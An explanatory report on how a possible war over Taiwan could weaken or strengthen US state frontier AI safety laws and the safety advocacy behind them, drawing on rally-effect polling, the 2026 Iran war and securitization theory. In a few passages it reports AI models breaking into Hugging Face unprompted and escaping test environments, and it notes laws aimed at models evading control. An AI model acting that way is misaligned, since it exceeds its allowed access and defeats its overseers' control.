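# How a war over Taiwan could affect AI safety regulation and safety advocacy at home

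## The war, the laws at stake and the argument

Taiwan is a self-governing island democracy of about 23 million people, which the People's Republic of China claims as its territory. The Chinese government says it would rather absorb the island by agreement, but it has never ruled out force. President Xi Jinping has ordered the Chinese military to be ready to invade by 2027, according to *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025). No war had begun by early December 2026.

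A war over Taiwan could also affect AI safety regulation in the United States, which is still new. Since September 2025, three states have passed the country's first safety laws for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Such laws are the core of AI safety regulation and aim to prevent severe harm by requiring, for example, published safety plans, incident reports and audits. A small movement of safety advocates supports these laws. It consists of researchers, employees and organizations who work in public or in politics for stronger safeguards on AI or for slower development. One forecast is that a Taiwan war would weaken both the laws and the movement. Because no such war has happened, the evidence for and against that forecast has to come from other wars and crises.

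### Forms a Taiwan war could take

The mildest form of conflict over Taiwan would be a customs quarantine. Chinese coast guard and customs vessels would order ships bound for Taiwan to submit to inspection or turn back, and the Chinese government could describe this as policing its own waters. Other governments would have to decide whether to send warships against inspectors. In a blockade, the Chinese navy and air force would close the island's ports and airspace by threat of force, which international law treats as an act of war. Taiwan imports almost all of its fuel, so a blockade could do severe damage without a landing. An invasion would probably open with missile strikes and continue with a landing across a strait about 130 kilometers wide at its narrowest. One form could lead to another, for example if a ship's crew refused inspection and someone fired.

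Each form could happen with or without American forces fighting. No treaty obliges the United States to defend Taiwan, and the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 commits it to supplying defensive arms but leaves open what it would do in a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that political dysfunction in Washington and public weariness with military ventures abroad have raised doubts about American willingness to fight. Whether the United States fights may matter more for its domestic politics than China's plan of attack. If the president answered a quarantine with sanctions, most Americans would experience the conflict as higher prices and missing goods, whereas a naval battle would bring American deaths.

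A war over Taiwan would affect AI because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the advanced chips used to train and run leading AI models. TSMC has made advanced chips in Arizona since 2025, but many still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns finished silicon into a usable processor. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the United States is unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Any form of war that stopped shipping would therefore stop most of the supply. The Lowy Institute cites a Bloomberg Economics estimate that puts the wider economic damage at $10 trillion, about a tenth of world output in 2024.

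### The laws as they stand in December 2026

No federal statute imposes safety duties on frontier developers. In *United States*, a lawyer's survey from late November 2026, Tam writes that the administration has mostly favored voluntary measures, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and that several bipartisan bills have yet to pass. The binding rules come from the states, whereas the European Union has a single AI Act for all its members.

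California's Senate Bill 53 came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The law's text, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must:

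- publish a safety plan for catastrophic risk and follow it;
- summarize their risk assessments in a public report with each new model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use only in-house.

The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could, in a single incident, contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Employees whose job is to assess such risks may report violations to the state attorney general or a federal authority, and the company may not retaliate.

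SB 53 also contains exceptions for federal activity and national security that would matter in a war. Lawful federal activity does not count as a source of catastrophic risk. A developer may redact its published documents to protect national security, though it must describe and justify the redactions as far as the security concern allows. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body.

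New York and Illinois modeled their laws on California's, but with shorter deadlines and higher fines. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers) describes the New York terms, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois terms.

| Law | In force | Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | Independent audit | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
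| California SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | Not required | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027; safety plan and audit from 1 January 2028 | 72 hours | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, took the longest to pass. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the act closer to SB 53. It also tied the heavier duties to a company's revenue instead of its computing power (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). A new state office will implement the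 act and oversee the large developers, The Paypers reports. Unlike the other two laws, the act has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the only one of the three laws that requires outside audits. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance and internal controls, and must publish a redacted copy of the result within 30 days. A war that began in 2027 would therefore start before the first mandatory audit.

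Newsom signed two further California laws on audits in September 2026. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework, in effect from 1 January 2027, under which the state will set requirements for private organizations that assess AI models. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. In *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Moses (2026) says that the SB 813 criteria are due in May 2027, that the registry starts in 2029, and that neither law requires developers to undergo an audit.

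Since October, New York has opened the portal through which large developers must register by 1 January. On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports them in the governor's own favorable terms. The experts proposed that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. The legislature would have to enact these proposals. New California bills ordinarily take effect the following January, and Moses notes that a faster route needs a two-thirds vote, a budget measure, an executive order or emergency powers.

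The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also widen incident reporting and add audit rules for recursive self-improvement, and that she may go ahead without Obernolte.

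### Who the safety advocates are

The movement is small. Moses cites an estimate that only 15 people work full-time on AI safety legislation in California, the state with the most such legislation. A California Legislature analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sponsors of SB 53. Other groups have gone to court. On 12 November 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI to stop them developing systems that, in the plaintiffs' words, "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks".

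Academics and former officials take part in the movement as advisers. Newsom's group included Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment at Johns Hopkins University, and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor who once advised the US AI Safety Institute. Some legislators are also part of the movement. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members of both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. The movement's most exposed members are employees of the developers. SB 53 protects a risk assessor who goes to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague, but its own list of protected disclosures does not include those made to the press.

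### The argument that war would weaken both

The pessimistic forecast rests on five premises.

1. War makes the public and Congress defer to the executive.
2. Officials and companies cast AI as an asset on which the nation's survival depends.
3. Safety bills that are still pending stall.
4. The executive gains legal means to set existing safety rules aside.
5. Critics of rapid AI development pay a price, such as lost access, lost work or charges of disloyalty.

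The conclusion is that AI safety regulation and safety advocacy would both end up weaker than they would have been without the war. Without a war, new federal rules look more likely in 2027 than they did in 2026. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But safety bills also fail in peacetime, so blaming the war for every stalled bill would overstate its effect. A frontier AI bill in Utah, for example, cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

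Deference to the executive usually begins with the rally effect, a short, sharp rise in public approval of a national leader when a war or crisis starts. That deference could hurt AI safety law only if it spread from military decisions to the regulation of private companies and influenced a Congress whose incoming majority has promised to investigate the administration's dealings with the technology industry.

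American officials already talk about AI as a matter of survival, even without a war. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick quote David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, as saying that neither the United States nor China can risk the other gaining a decisive advantage. In October 2026 the Justice Department set up a Super Intelligence Task Force under a mandate that American leadership in AI "be safeguarded against compromise", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. War would add a material reason for such language, because with Taiwan's factories cut off, American companies might be unable for years to replace the advanced chips in their data centers. Officials could come to regard those machines, and the models on them, as a wartime reserve.

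Whether a war would stall pending bills depends partly on whether they are in Congress or a state legislature. A war would crowd Congress's calendar with votes on military budgets and war powers. State legislatures don't vote on these, and they have passed all of the frontier AI laws so far. War might still slow them if a $10 trillion shock emptied state treasuries, or if a governor were reluctant to oppose a wartime president.

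The premise about legal means could hold even if the war produced no rally in public support. The Defense Production Act of 1950 already lets the president give defense orders priority and direct parts of private industry. SB 53's exception for federal contracts applies even without an emergency. If a contract strictly conflicted with one of the law's duties, that duty would not apply to the extent of the conflict. The open questions for this premise are how the executive would use powers it mostly already has and whether courts would allow it.

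The harm critics suffer for speaking out affects advocacy first and law only later, because legislators write different laws when they hear from fewer experts and insiders. There are so few full-time advocates that losing a handful of people or funders would quickly affect advocacy.

### The case that war could bring stricter rules

The opposing view starts from the observation that governments often regulate hardest after a fright. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face without being told to. Legislators of both parties responded with a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of catastrophic harm (Law360, *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*). California's November proposals likewise followed dozens of incidents in which AI models escaped their test environments.

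In both cases, though, the danger came from AI itself. A Chinese blockade would make Americans afraid of China, and a natural response to that fear is to build more capable American AI. The optimistic view is stronger if the war includes harm that the public blames on AI, such as an attack by autonomous software on American hospitals or power lines.

Much also depends on what "stricter" means. A wartime government might require AI developers to guard their buildings, vet their staff, keep research secret and limit who may use a model. Some of these rules would reduce the risk of theft or misuse. But the rules would do little for a citizen who wants to read a company's safety plan, and could make publishing one illegal. A war could therefore increase control of AI developers while reducing the public reporting that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require.

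The loss of chips could also help or hinder regulation. If developers could not train larger models, the most serious risks might recede for a while and give legislators time to act, but legislators might equally see less reason to act.

### What makes an analogy good

Earlier cases help with the forecast only to the extent that they resemble a Taiwan war in the ways that drive domestic politics. One of these is who was attacked. The attacks of September 11, 2001 killed people in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania, and Americans who felt in danger demanded action. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 did not target the European Union's members, which were neighbors and suppliers of arms. If China blockaded Taiwan and the United States responded with sanctions, that would be more like the European case. A Chinese missile attack on American bases in Japan or Guam would be much more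 like September 11 or Pearl Harbor.

The length of a war matters because lawmaking is slow. The RAISE Act took effect about eighteen months after the legislature passed it. A six-week crisis could end before it delayed any bill by more than a session, though an emergency order issued during the crisis might remain in force after it ended. A war of several years would span whole terms of Congress, the first Illinois audits and the start of California's auditor registry. Short wars are therefore weak evidence for the effects of a long one, and the 2026 war with Iran, the most recent case, has had the least time to show lasting effects.

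It also matters whether the regulated technology was a weapon. Telephone records and email, the subject of the privacy fights after 2001, were sources of intelligence. The atomic bomb was a weapon, and the American government built it, owned it and kept it secret. AI falls between the two because the same model may draft a school essay and plan a military operation. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick report that the Chinese military is already building AI into autonomous systems and operational planning. The more a war made frontier models look like arms, the more the atomic precedent would apply. It would still be an imperfect fit, because in 1945 atomic technology had no private developers with hundreds of millions of customers and no state laws already governing it.

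## The rally effect: when war leads the public to back its leaders

The first premise of the pessimistic forecast, deference to the executive, rests largely on the rally effect, which the political scientist John Mueller was the first to study systematically. In *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970), Mueller analyzed Americans' answers to a question that the Gallup Poll asked some 300 times between 1945 and January 1969, whether they approved of the way the president was handling his job. He used regression analysis to separate four influences on the answers: time in office, economic slumps, wars and major international events.

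According to Good Authority's *Why aren't Americans rallying around Biden during a war?* (2022), Mueller thought an event could set off a rally if it was international, involved the United States, and was specific, dramatic and sharply focused. The president didn't have to handle it well. John F. Kennedy's approval rose after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, though Mueller thought this was partly because Kennedy was new in office. Mueller treated war as a separate variable, and a long war can reduce support for a president. He quotes Lyndon Johnson's estimate that Vietnam had lowered Johnson's poll ratings by 20 points.

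The best-known rallies were very large. Ramsay and Gallagher (2026), in *War with No Rally-Round-the-Flag*, a review of American polling from the University of Maryland, cite three:

- Jimmy Carter gained 26 points after the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979.
- George H. W. Bush gained 30 after the quick victory in the Gulf War of 1991.
- George W. Bush gained 39, to reach 90 percent, after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

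Most of the 2001 rise came within days. Gallup measured a 35-point gain between a poll that ended on 10 September and one that began on 14 September (Baum, 2002, *The Constituent Foundations of the Rally-Round-the-Flag Phenomenon*). Pearl Harbor, the closest earlier parallel, raised Franklin Roosevelt's approval by only 12 points.

Rallies on this scale are rare, and they fade. In *I graphed every president's approval rating during "rally around the flag" events*, Morris (2026) found clear double-digit rises in net approval (the share of people who approve minus the share who disapprove) for only three conflicts: the Second World War (19 points), the Gulf War (29) and the Iraq War (17). Carter and the elder Bush both lost the election that followed their rallies. A rally could therefore help a president pass an emergency bill within weeks, but it would help much less with a bill that takes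 a year.

### Patriotism or a silent opposition

Mueller attributed rallies to patriotism, arguing that people side with their country's leader when foreigners threaten it. Brody, a political scientist at Stanford, and his co-author Shapiro disagreed. Their data suggested that a rally appears only if opposition leaders do not openly criticize the president's policy. Early in a crisis the administration is the main source of news, so critics have little to go on, reporters have few critics to quote, and the public moves toward the one view it hears.

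In a polarized country, the two accounts lead to different forecasts. If patriotism causes rallies, a frightening enough attack should still raise a president's approval, whatever the other party's leaders say about him. But if rallies depend on opposition leaders staying silent, they should have become rare, because those leaders now criticize presidents from the first day of a crisis.

Events since 2001 mostly fit the second forecast. When an attack in Afghanistan killed American troops in August 2021, several Republicans called on President Joe Biden to resign, and Roll Call (2021) declared the rally effect "functionally over" for the foreseeable future. Biden also gained little from Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Many Republican senators backed much of his response, but Donald Trump called Vladimir Putin a "genius". Good Authority reports that in a survey of 1,325 adults a month after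 the invasion, 79 percent of Republicans said Biden rarely or never acted in the national interest, and 83 percent said the same of Putin.

The 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden is harder for Brody's account to explain. Politicians of both parties praised Barack Obama for it, yet his approval rose little, according to a London School of Economics blog post (LSE 2021). Baum's work suggests a reason. He argues that a rally consists mainly of people who only weakly disapprove of the president, most of whom belong to the other party or to none. The president's own supporters already approve, and firm opponents can explain away any good news. As more people settle into firm approval or disapproval, fewer are left to rally, even when the opposition keeps quiet. The same logic would explain Roosevelt's small gain after Pearl Harbor if he was already popular. Andrew Payne of the think tank Chatham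 House told the Miami Herald that presidents can increasingly rally only their own partisans. Such a rally would barely register in national polls, because those people approved already.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader. Ramsay and Gallagher reviewed polls taken from then until 30 April, when a rally was most likely. They included only polls from organizations that publish their full questionnaires and methods.

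No poll found majority support for the war. Fox News came closest, with an even split in a poll that began on the day of the attack. CNN found 41 percent in favor at the same time, and a Marist poll that ended on 4 March found 44 percent. Every later poll found less support than that, and almost all those taken after the first week found support in the 30s. In YouGov's polls, which asked about "the war with Iran", support was 34 percent in early April and 31 percent by 20 April. Trump's average approval was 41 percent just before the attack and 39 percent on 7 April, when the two sides announced a ceasefire.

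Ramsay and Gallagher warn against attributing the fall in approval to the war alone. In the same period, the administration took two other unpopular actions: it imposed large tariffs and used lethal force against citizens protesting its immigration raids. Differences between polling firms can also look like changes over time. Respondents were less supportive when a question used the word "war" instead of "military action", and when it named Trump. There was still no large rally, since support didn't rise with any of the wordings. A small rally among Republicans could have gone unnoticed, because most of them approved of Trump from the start.

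The missing rally does not settle which account is right. Democratic voters heavily opposed the war, and Brookings' *The political consequences of the Iran war* (2026) describes the party as nearly unanimous against it, as Brody's account would require. Yet Ramsay and Gallagher note that leading Democrats mostly just demanded a vote in Congress and offered no alternative policy. The public had also made up its mind almost at once, before much of the debate. Hurley, in *Does U.S. public opinion support President Trump on the war in Iran?*, stresses the administration's lack of preparation. The elder Bush spent months before the Gulf War building a coalition and preparing the public, and the younger Bush argued for the invasion of Iraq for about six months. Trump skipped this stage, then gave five objectives at once, from destroying missiles to encouraging Iranians to overthrow their government.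 Hurley thinks a modest shift among independents was possible, but none came.

Approval of the war and approval of the president have diverged since. The Reagan Institute polled 2,508 adults in November without mentioning Trump. RealClearPolitics' *Reagan Institute Poll* (2026) reports that 45 percent approved of the year's military actions against Iran, down from 54 percent in June. The poll also found 55 percent in favor of expanding air and naval operations. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, only 26 percent approved of Trump's handling of Iran. A president can therefore gain no support from a war even when many people want to escalate it.

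Voters did not reward Trump for the Iran war. In a survey by the Institute for Global Affairs, 44 percent said a candidate's support for the war made them less likely to vote for that candidate, while 13 percent said more likely, according to The American Conservative's *Iran War Day 256*. Trump conceded that the war had contributed to his party's midterm losses, as ETV Bharat's *With Shifting Iran Rhetoric Following US Elections, Trump Leaves Mideast In Limbo* (2026) reports.

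### Congress and AI bills during the Iran war

Lawmakers decide what happens to AI bills, and they may defer to a president even when the public opposes his war. After September 11, the president had both public approval and lawmakers' deference, and Congress passed the Patriot Act by wide margins within weeks. In 2026, most Americans opposed the Iran war and wanted Congress to vote on it, yet Democrats' first attempts to restrict it under the War Powers Resolution failed. By early June one had passed the House, 215 to 208, but only four Republicans voted for it, and Brookings saw no immediate prospect of the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto. Republican members stood by the president without a rally, most likely out of party loyalty, which will count for less once Democrats control both houses in January 2027. Senate Democrats have already proposed attaching limits on Iran war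 funding to a stopgap spending bill, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

The table compares the timing of the main frontier AI measures with the course of the war, to help show whether lawmakers also deferred to the president on AI during it.

| 2026 | Iran war | Frontier AI measures |
|---|---|---|
| March | American and Israeli bombing | Governor Hochul signs New York's amended RAISE Act; Utah's legislature adjourns without passing its frontier AI bill |
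| April | Ceasefire from 7 April; American naval blockade from 13 April | No new state safety law |
| May | Shaky ceasefire | No new state safety law |
| June | New deal with Iran | No new state safety law |
| July | Heavier strikes late in the month; several Americans die | Illinois enacts SB 315; House members introduce the FRONTIER Act |
| August | No settlement | No new state safety law |
| September | Trump still threatens new strikes | California enacts two laws on AI auditing; developers sign the voluntary White House accord |
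| October | Trump still threatens new strikes | Justice Department creates its Super Intelligence Task Force |
| November | Trump calls the war "militarily" over | Governor Newsom's experts propose stricter rules; Representative Trahan works on a stronger FRONTIER Act |

On this record, state safety legislation advanced during the war. The clearest weakening was New York's amendment of the RAISE Act in March, but Hochul and the legislature had agreed to it in December 2025, before the war, when she signed the original. The Utah bill failed after the White House opposed it, and Trump had signed an order against state AI laws that same December. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the military use of its models also began before the first strikes. No federal frontier AI bill became law during the war, but none had before it either.

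The table is still poor evidence about causes. We cannot observe how many AI laws the same legislatures would have passed in 2026 without the war, which may have delayed a federal bill. Legislators also had a reason to act that had nothing to do with Iran, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Iran is not a rival in frontier AI, so opponents of regulation could not plausibly argue that a safety plan published in California would help it win, as they could with China. Most importantly, the war produced no rally, so we cannot learn from it what lawmakers do when a president's approval jumps by 30 points. At most, the table is evidence that state legislatures can still pass AI safety laws during an unpopular war against a country without advanced AI.

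### A rally over Taiwan

A rally would be most likely after a surprise attack. Suppose that China opened an invasion by firing missiles at American bases in Japan and Guam, killing hundreds of people. The attack would meet all of Mueller's conditions, and the patriotic account predicts a sharp rise in approval. Brody's account predicts one too if Democratic leaders held back their criticism, as they did in 2001. They might do so for a few weeks, but the Republican reaction to the 2021 attack in Afghanistan suggests that they might not. That attack, however, came during a disputed withdrawal at the end of an unpopular war, whereas this one would start a war.

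Even then, Trump would be unlikely to match Bush's 90 percent. By mid-August his approval was around 36 percent, five points below its prewar level. That leaves room for a large rise, but many of the people who don't approve of him look like firm opponents. When CNN asked at the start of the Iran war how much people trusted Trump to make the right decisions about using force there, 43 percent answered "not at all". If none of them came to approve of him, his approval could not pass 57 percent. This ceiling is rough, because distrust over Iran might soften after an attack on Americans, and a different president would start from different numbers.

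A disputed intervention looks much more like Iran. If China imposed a customs quarantine and the president sent warships to escort merchant vessels through it, no American would have died, and members of both parties could argue that the risk of war was too high. In that case, Brody's account predicts no rally, and the patriotic account predicts a small one at most. The president would have some advantages that Trump lacked in February. China would have acted first, so he could describe the escort as defense, and Hurley notes that Americans have historically been more willing to support force when it is described that way. A quarantine might also last weeks before any shooting, leaving time to consult Congress and make a public case.

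The size of a rally would also depend on when the war began. Taiwan's deputy foreign minister, Chen Ming-chi, has warned that China could "launch something major" after the island's 2028 elections, Newsroom America reports. An attack that year would fall in the last year of Trump's term, with Democrats in control of Congress and an American presidential election approaching. Baum draws opposite predictions about rallies under divided government from two theories. Control of Congress gives the opposition a prominent platform for criticism, which should shrink a rally. But under divided government, fewer opposition voters already approve of the president, so more of them could rally. In a presidential election year the first effect seems more likely to dominate, since the Democratic candidate would have strong reason to use that platform.

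Polls show that Americans are broadly concerned about Taiwan, which is a weaker commitment than being willing to fight for it. In the Reagan Institute's June survey, nearly two-thirds of Americans said that Taiwan's security matters to U.S. security, a view shared across party lines (Focus Taiwan, *Two-thirds of Americans say Taiwan's security matters to U.S*, 2026). The survey also found that 74 percent were concerned that China might seize the island (CNA, *民調：2/3美國受訪者認為 台灣安全攸關美國安全繁榮*, 2026).

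By November, support for helping Taiwan against China had fallen in the institute's later survey, although 68 percent favored recognizing the island's independence, Vlădescu (2026) reports in *Jumătate dintre tinerii americani cred că statul Israel e inamic al SUA*. According to RealClearPolitics, the share of Americans who want their country to take the lead abroad had dropped from 64 to 57 percent in a year, and 69 percent said a president should need congressional approval before a sustained campaign. The Iran polls also suggest that people would answer questions about Taiwan less favorably if the questions mentioned war, ground troops or Trump.

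Even so, concern about Taiwan crosses party lines as support for the Iran war never did, and this could matter more for AI law than the president's approval. Democrats might attack Trump for doing too little to stop China. That would keep his approval from rallying, but it would not make them defend AI safety rules. A senator who distrusts Trump and voted against his war in Iran could still vote to exempt military AI from a safety law if she believed it would help Taiwan hold out. Vlădescu reports that Americans are becoming more skeptical of the military's use of AI, which might make such a vote harder to defend to her voters.

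## Securitization: treating AI as a matter of national survival

A senator who votes in wartime to exempt military AI from a safety law has accepted that the nation's survival is at stake and that ordinary rules must therefore be set aside. International relations scholars call the process of winning acceptance for such claims securitization. Their theory helps explain how lawmakers could set aside safety laws even if the war did not rally the public behind the government.

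### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver asked what leaders do when they call something a threat to security, whereas most earlier writers on security had asked whether the threat was real. He drew on the idea from the philosophy of language that people can perform an act by speaking, as when they make a promise or name a ship. In the same way, a leader who calls a problem a matter of security claims a special right to use whatever means will stop it.

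Wæver, a Danish political scientist, developed securitization theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). According to Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), they kept the traditional idea that security is about survival, but added that people can come to see economic, environmental, political or societal issues, as well as military ones, as urgent matters of life and death.

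Suppose that during a Chinese blockade the president tells Congress that the United States will lose unless its AI developers can work without interference from the states, and asks it to suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The president is the speaker, or "securitizing actor". The United States is the "referent object", the thing said to be threatened. Congress is the audience. The suspension is the extraordinary measure because it goes "beyond rules that would otherwise bind". *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border*, published by E-International Relations, quotes that phrase from the 1998 book. If Congress refuses, the attempt to securitize AI has failed. If it agrees, normal politics returns only when someone restores the laws or lets legislators argue about them again on ordinary terms. Wæver calls this step desecuritization.

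Most official talk about AI and national security is ordinary politics. A senator who says that AI matters to defense and asks for a bigger research budget is still working within the usual rules, because colleagues can reduce or reject the request. A speaker tries to securitize AI by claiming that survival is at stake and asking to set those rules aside.

One attempt to securitize AI failed in 2025. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The Senate removed it. Senators had other reasons to object, including the rights of their own states, but the episode suggests that warnings about losing the race were not enough on their own to displace state law in peacetime.

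Critics have found the audience the vaguest part of the theory. The review article *'Securitization' revisited* points out that the 1998 book says little about how to tell whether an audience has accepted a claim. It also distinguishes between an audience's moral support and its formal mandate. In 2003, for example, the British prime minister, Tony Blair, won Parliament's agreement to invade Iraq without winning over the public. If the public rallied behind a president after an attack on Taiwan, he would have moral support. He might not need a new mandate if he used existing powers, such as those in the Defense Production Act.

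Other critics think the theory puts too much weight on the declaration itself. *‘Securitization’ revisited* adopts Thierry Balzacq's definition, in which a speaker uses analogies, emotions and policy tools, fitted to the context, until an audience sees a threat that demands an immediate response. Context would matter greatly over Taiwan, since a statement about AI and survival that went unnoticed in a quiet year could persuade Congress to pass a bill in the week after Chinese missiles sank an American ship. McDonald, in *Securitization and the Construction of Security*, objects that the framework looks only at dominant actors, the moment when they intervene, and their naming of threats. His objection fits AI well, because years of export controls, lobbying and speeches about China would have prepared the audience before any wartime president spoke.

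### When securitization might be justified

Wæver was wary of security language in general and wanted "less security, more politics". He had in mind the communist governments of Eastern Europe, whose leaders could label almost any unwelcome change a threat to the state and then suppress it. Floyd, in *Symposium introduction*, thinks that emergency measures are sometimes right, as in a lethal epidemic, and adapts the theory of just war to say when. A government may begin to securitize an issue only if five conditions hold:

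- there is a real threat to the survival of something, whatever leaders call it;
- the thing under threat deserves protection, because it meets basic human needs;
- those who invoke the threat sincerely mean to protect that thing;
- the expected good exceeds the expected harm;
- emergency measures are more likely to succeed than less harmful alternatives.

Floyd adds conditions for carrying out securitization, such as using measures aimed only at the threat and respecting certain human rights. She also holds that the government must end the measures once the threat has gone.

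The hypothetical suspension of SB 53 would probably fail this test. An invasion would be a real threat to Taiwan's political order, which the United States might justly help to defend. But the president would also have to show that suspending the law gave Taiwan a better chance than a milder step would. That would be difficult because SB 53 already does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. Posting emergency guards at a chip plant would pass the test more easily.

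It is less clear that such conditions would restrain anyone during a war. Ian Loader, a criminologist who replied to Floyd in the same symposium, observes that officials often deny securitizing an issue while they do it, and that such moments are full of excitement and anxiety. The conditions are therefore more useful to a court, a journalist or a later Congress than to a president in the first week of a war.

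### AI as a prize and AI as a danger

Leaders can securitize AI in two opposed ways. They can present China as the threat and AI as an asset the nation must win first, in which case the natural emergency measures are money, chips and relief from regulation. Or they can present AI itself as the threat, because it might help terrorists or escape human control, in which case the natural measures are testing, limits on access and perhaps a power to shut models down.

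Officials could see a model with strong cyberattack skills as either an asset or a danger. Suppose an American developer finds, two weeks into a blockade, that its newest model can discover unknown flaws in the software of ports and power stations and write working attacks on them. Defense officials who saw an asset would want to use the model against Chinese logistics at once. They might sign an emergency contract, shorten testing and ask the developer to publish nothing about the model's abilities. Officials who saw a danger would worry that a thief could copy the model or that criminals could use it against American hospitals. They might delay its release, restrict it to vetted users and require the developer to guard it more closely.

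A wartime government could easily give an AI model to the military while keeping it from everyone else. This seems the most likely result, since the same officials would have reason to use the model as a weapon and to keep it secret. This arrangement would reduce the risk of public misuse, but the military would use the model more widely and with less testing.

Some speakers already join the two descriptions. Abiri cites congressional testimony from July 2023 in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned of "extraordinarily grave threats" to US national security from AI within two to three years. Amodei also argued that pausing American development would hand power to adversaries. A listener who fully accepted his warning could become more convinced that American companies must keep developing AI.

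In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes. On 14 February Britain announced that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on serious risks, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks and other crimes, and not on bias or freedom of speech. On 3 June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. Yet CAISI's tasks included testing models for cyber, biological and chemical-weapon risks, looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign models, and promoting American dominance of international AI standards.

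Neither government used emergency powers to rename its institute, so the renamings were not securitization in the strict sense. They are still relevant to what advocates might gain or lose by talking about security. Both institutes kept testing for catastrophic risks under their new names, but the British institute dropped bias from its work. A change of government in Washington and Britain's search for economic growth may explain much of the shift, so it is hard to tell how much the word "security" protected the testing.

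### The argument that rules must wait until the race is won

When officials treat AI as an asset in a race, the result is a doctrine that Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that the national security gained from each extra month of speed outweighs any risk that oversight would remove. Senator Ted Cruz wanted to beat China by innovating faster rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state rules might undermine national security. Abiri sees a milder version in Beijing, where regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and ideological controls.

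The doctrine depends on three assumptions, all of which Abiri thinks are false: that a lead gained by moving fast will last, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that reaching the frontier first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

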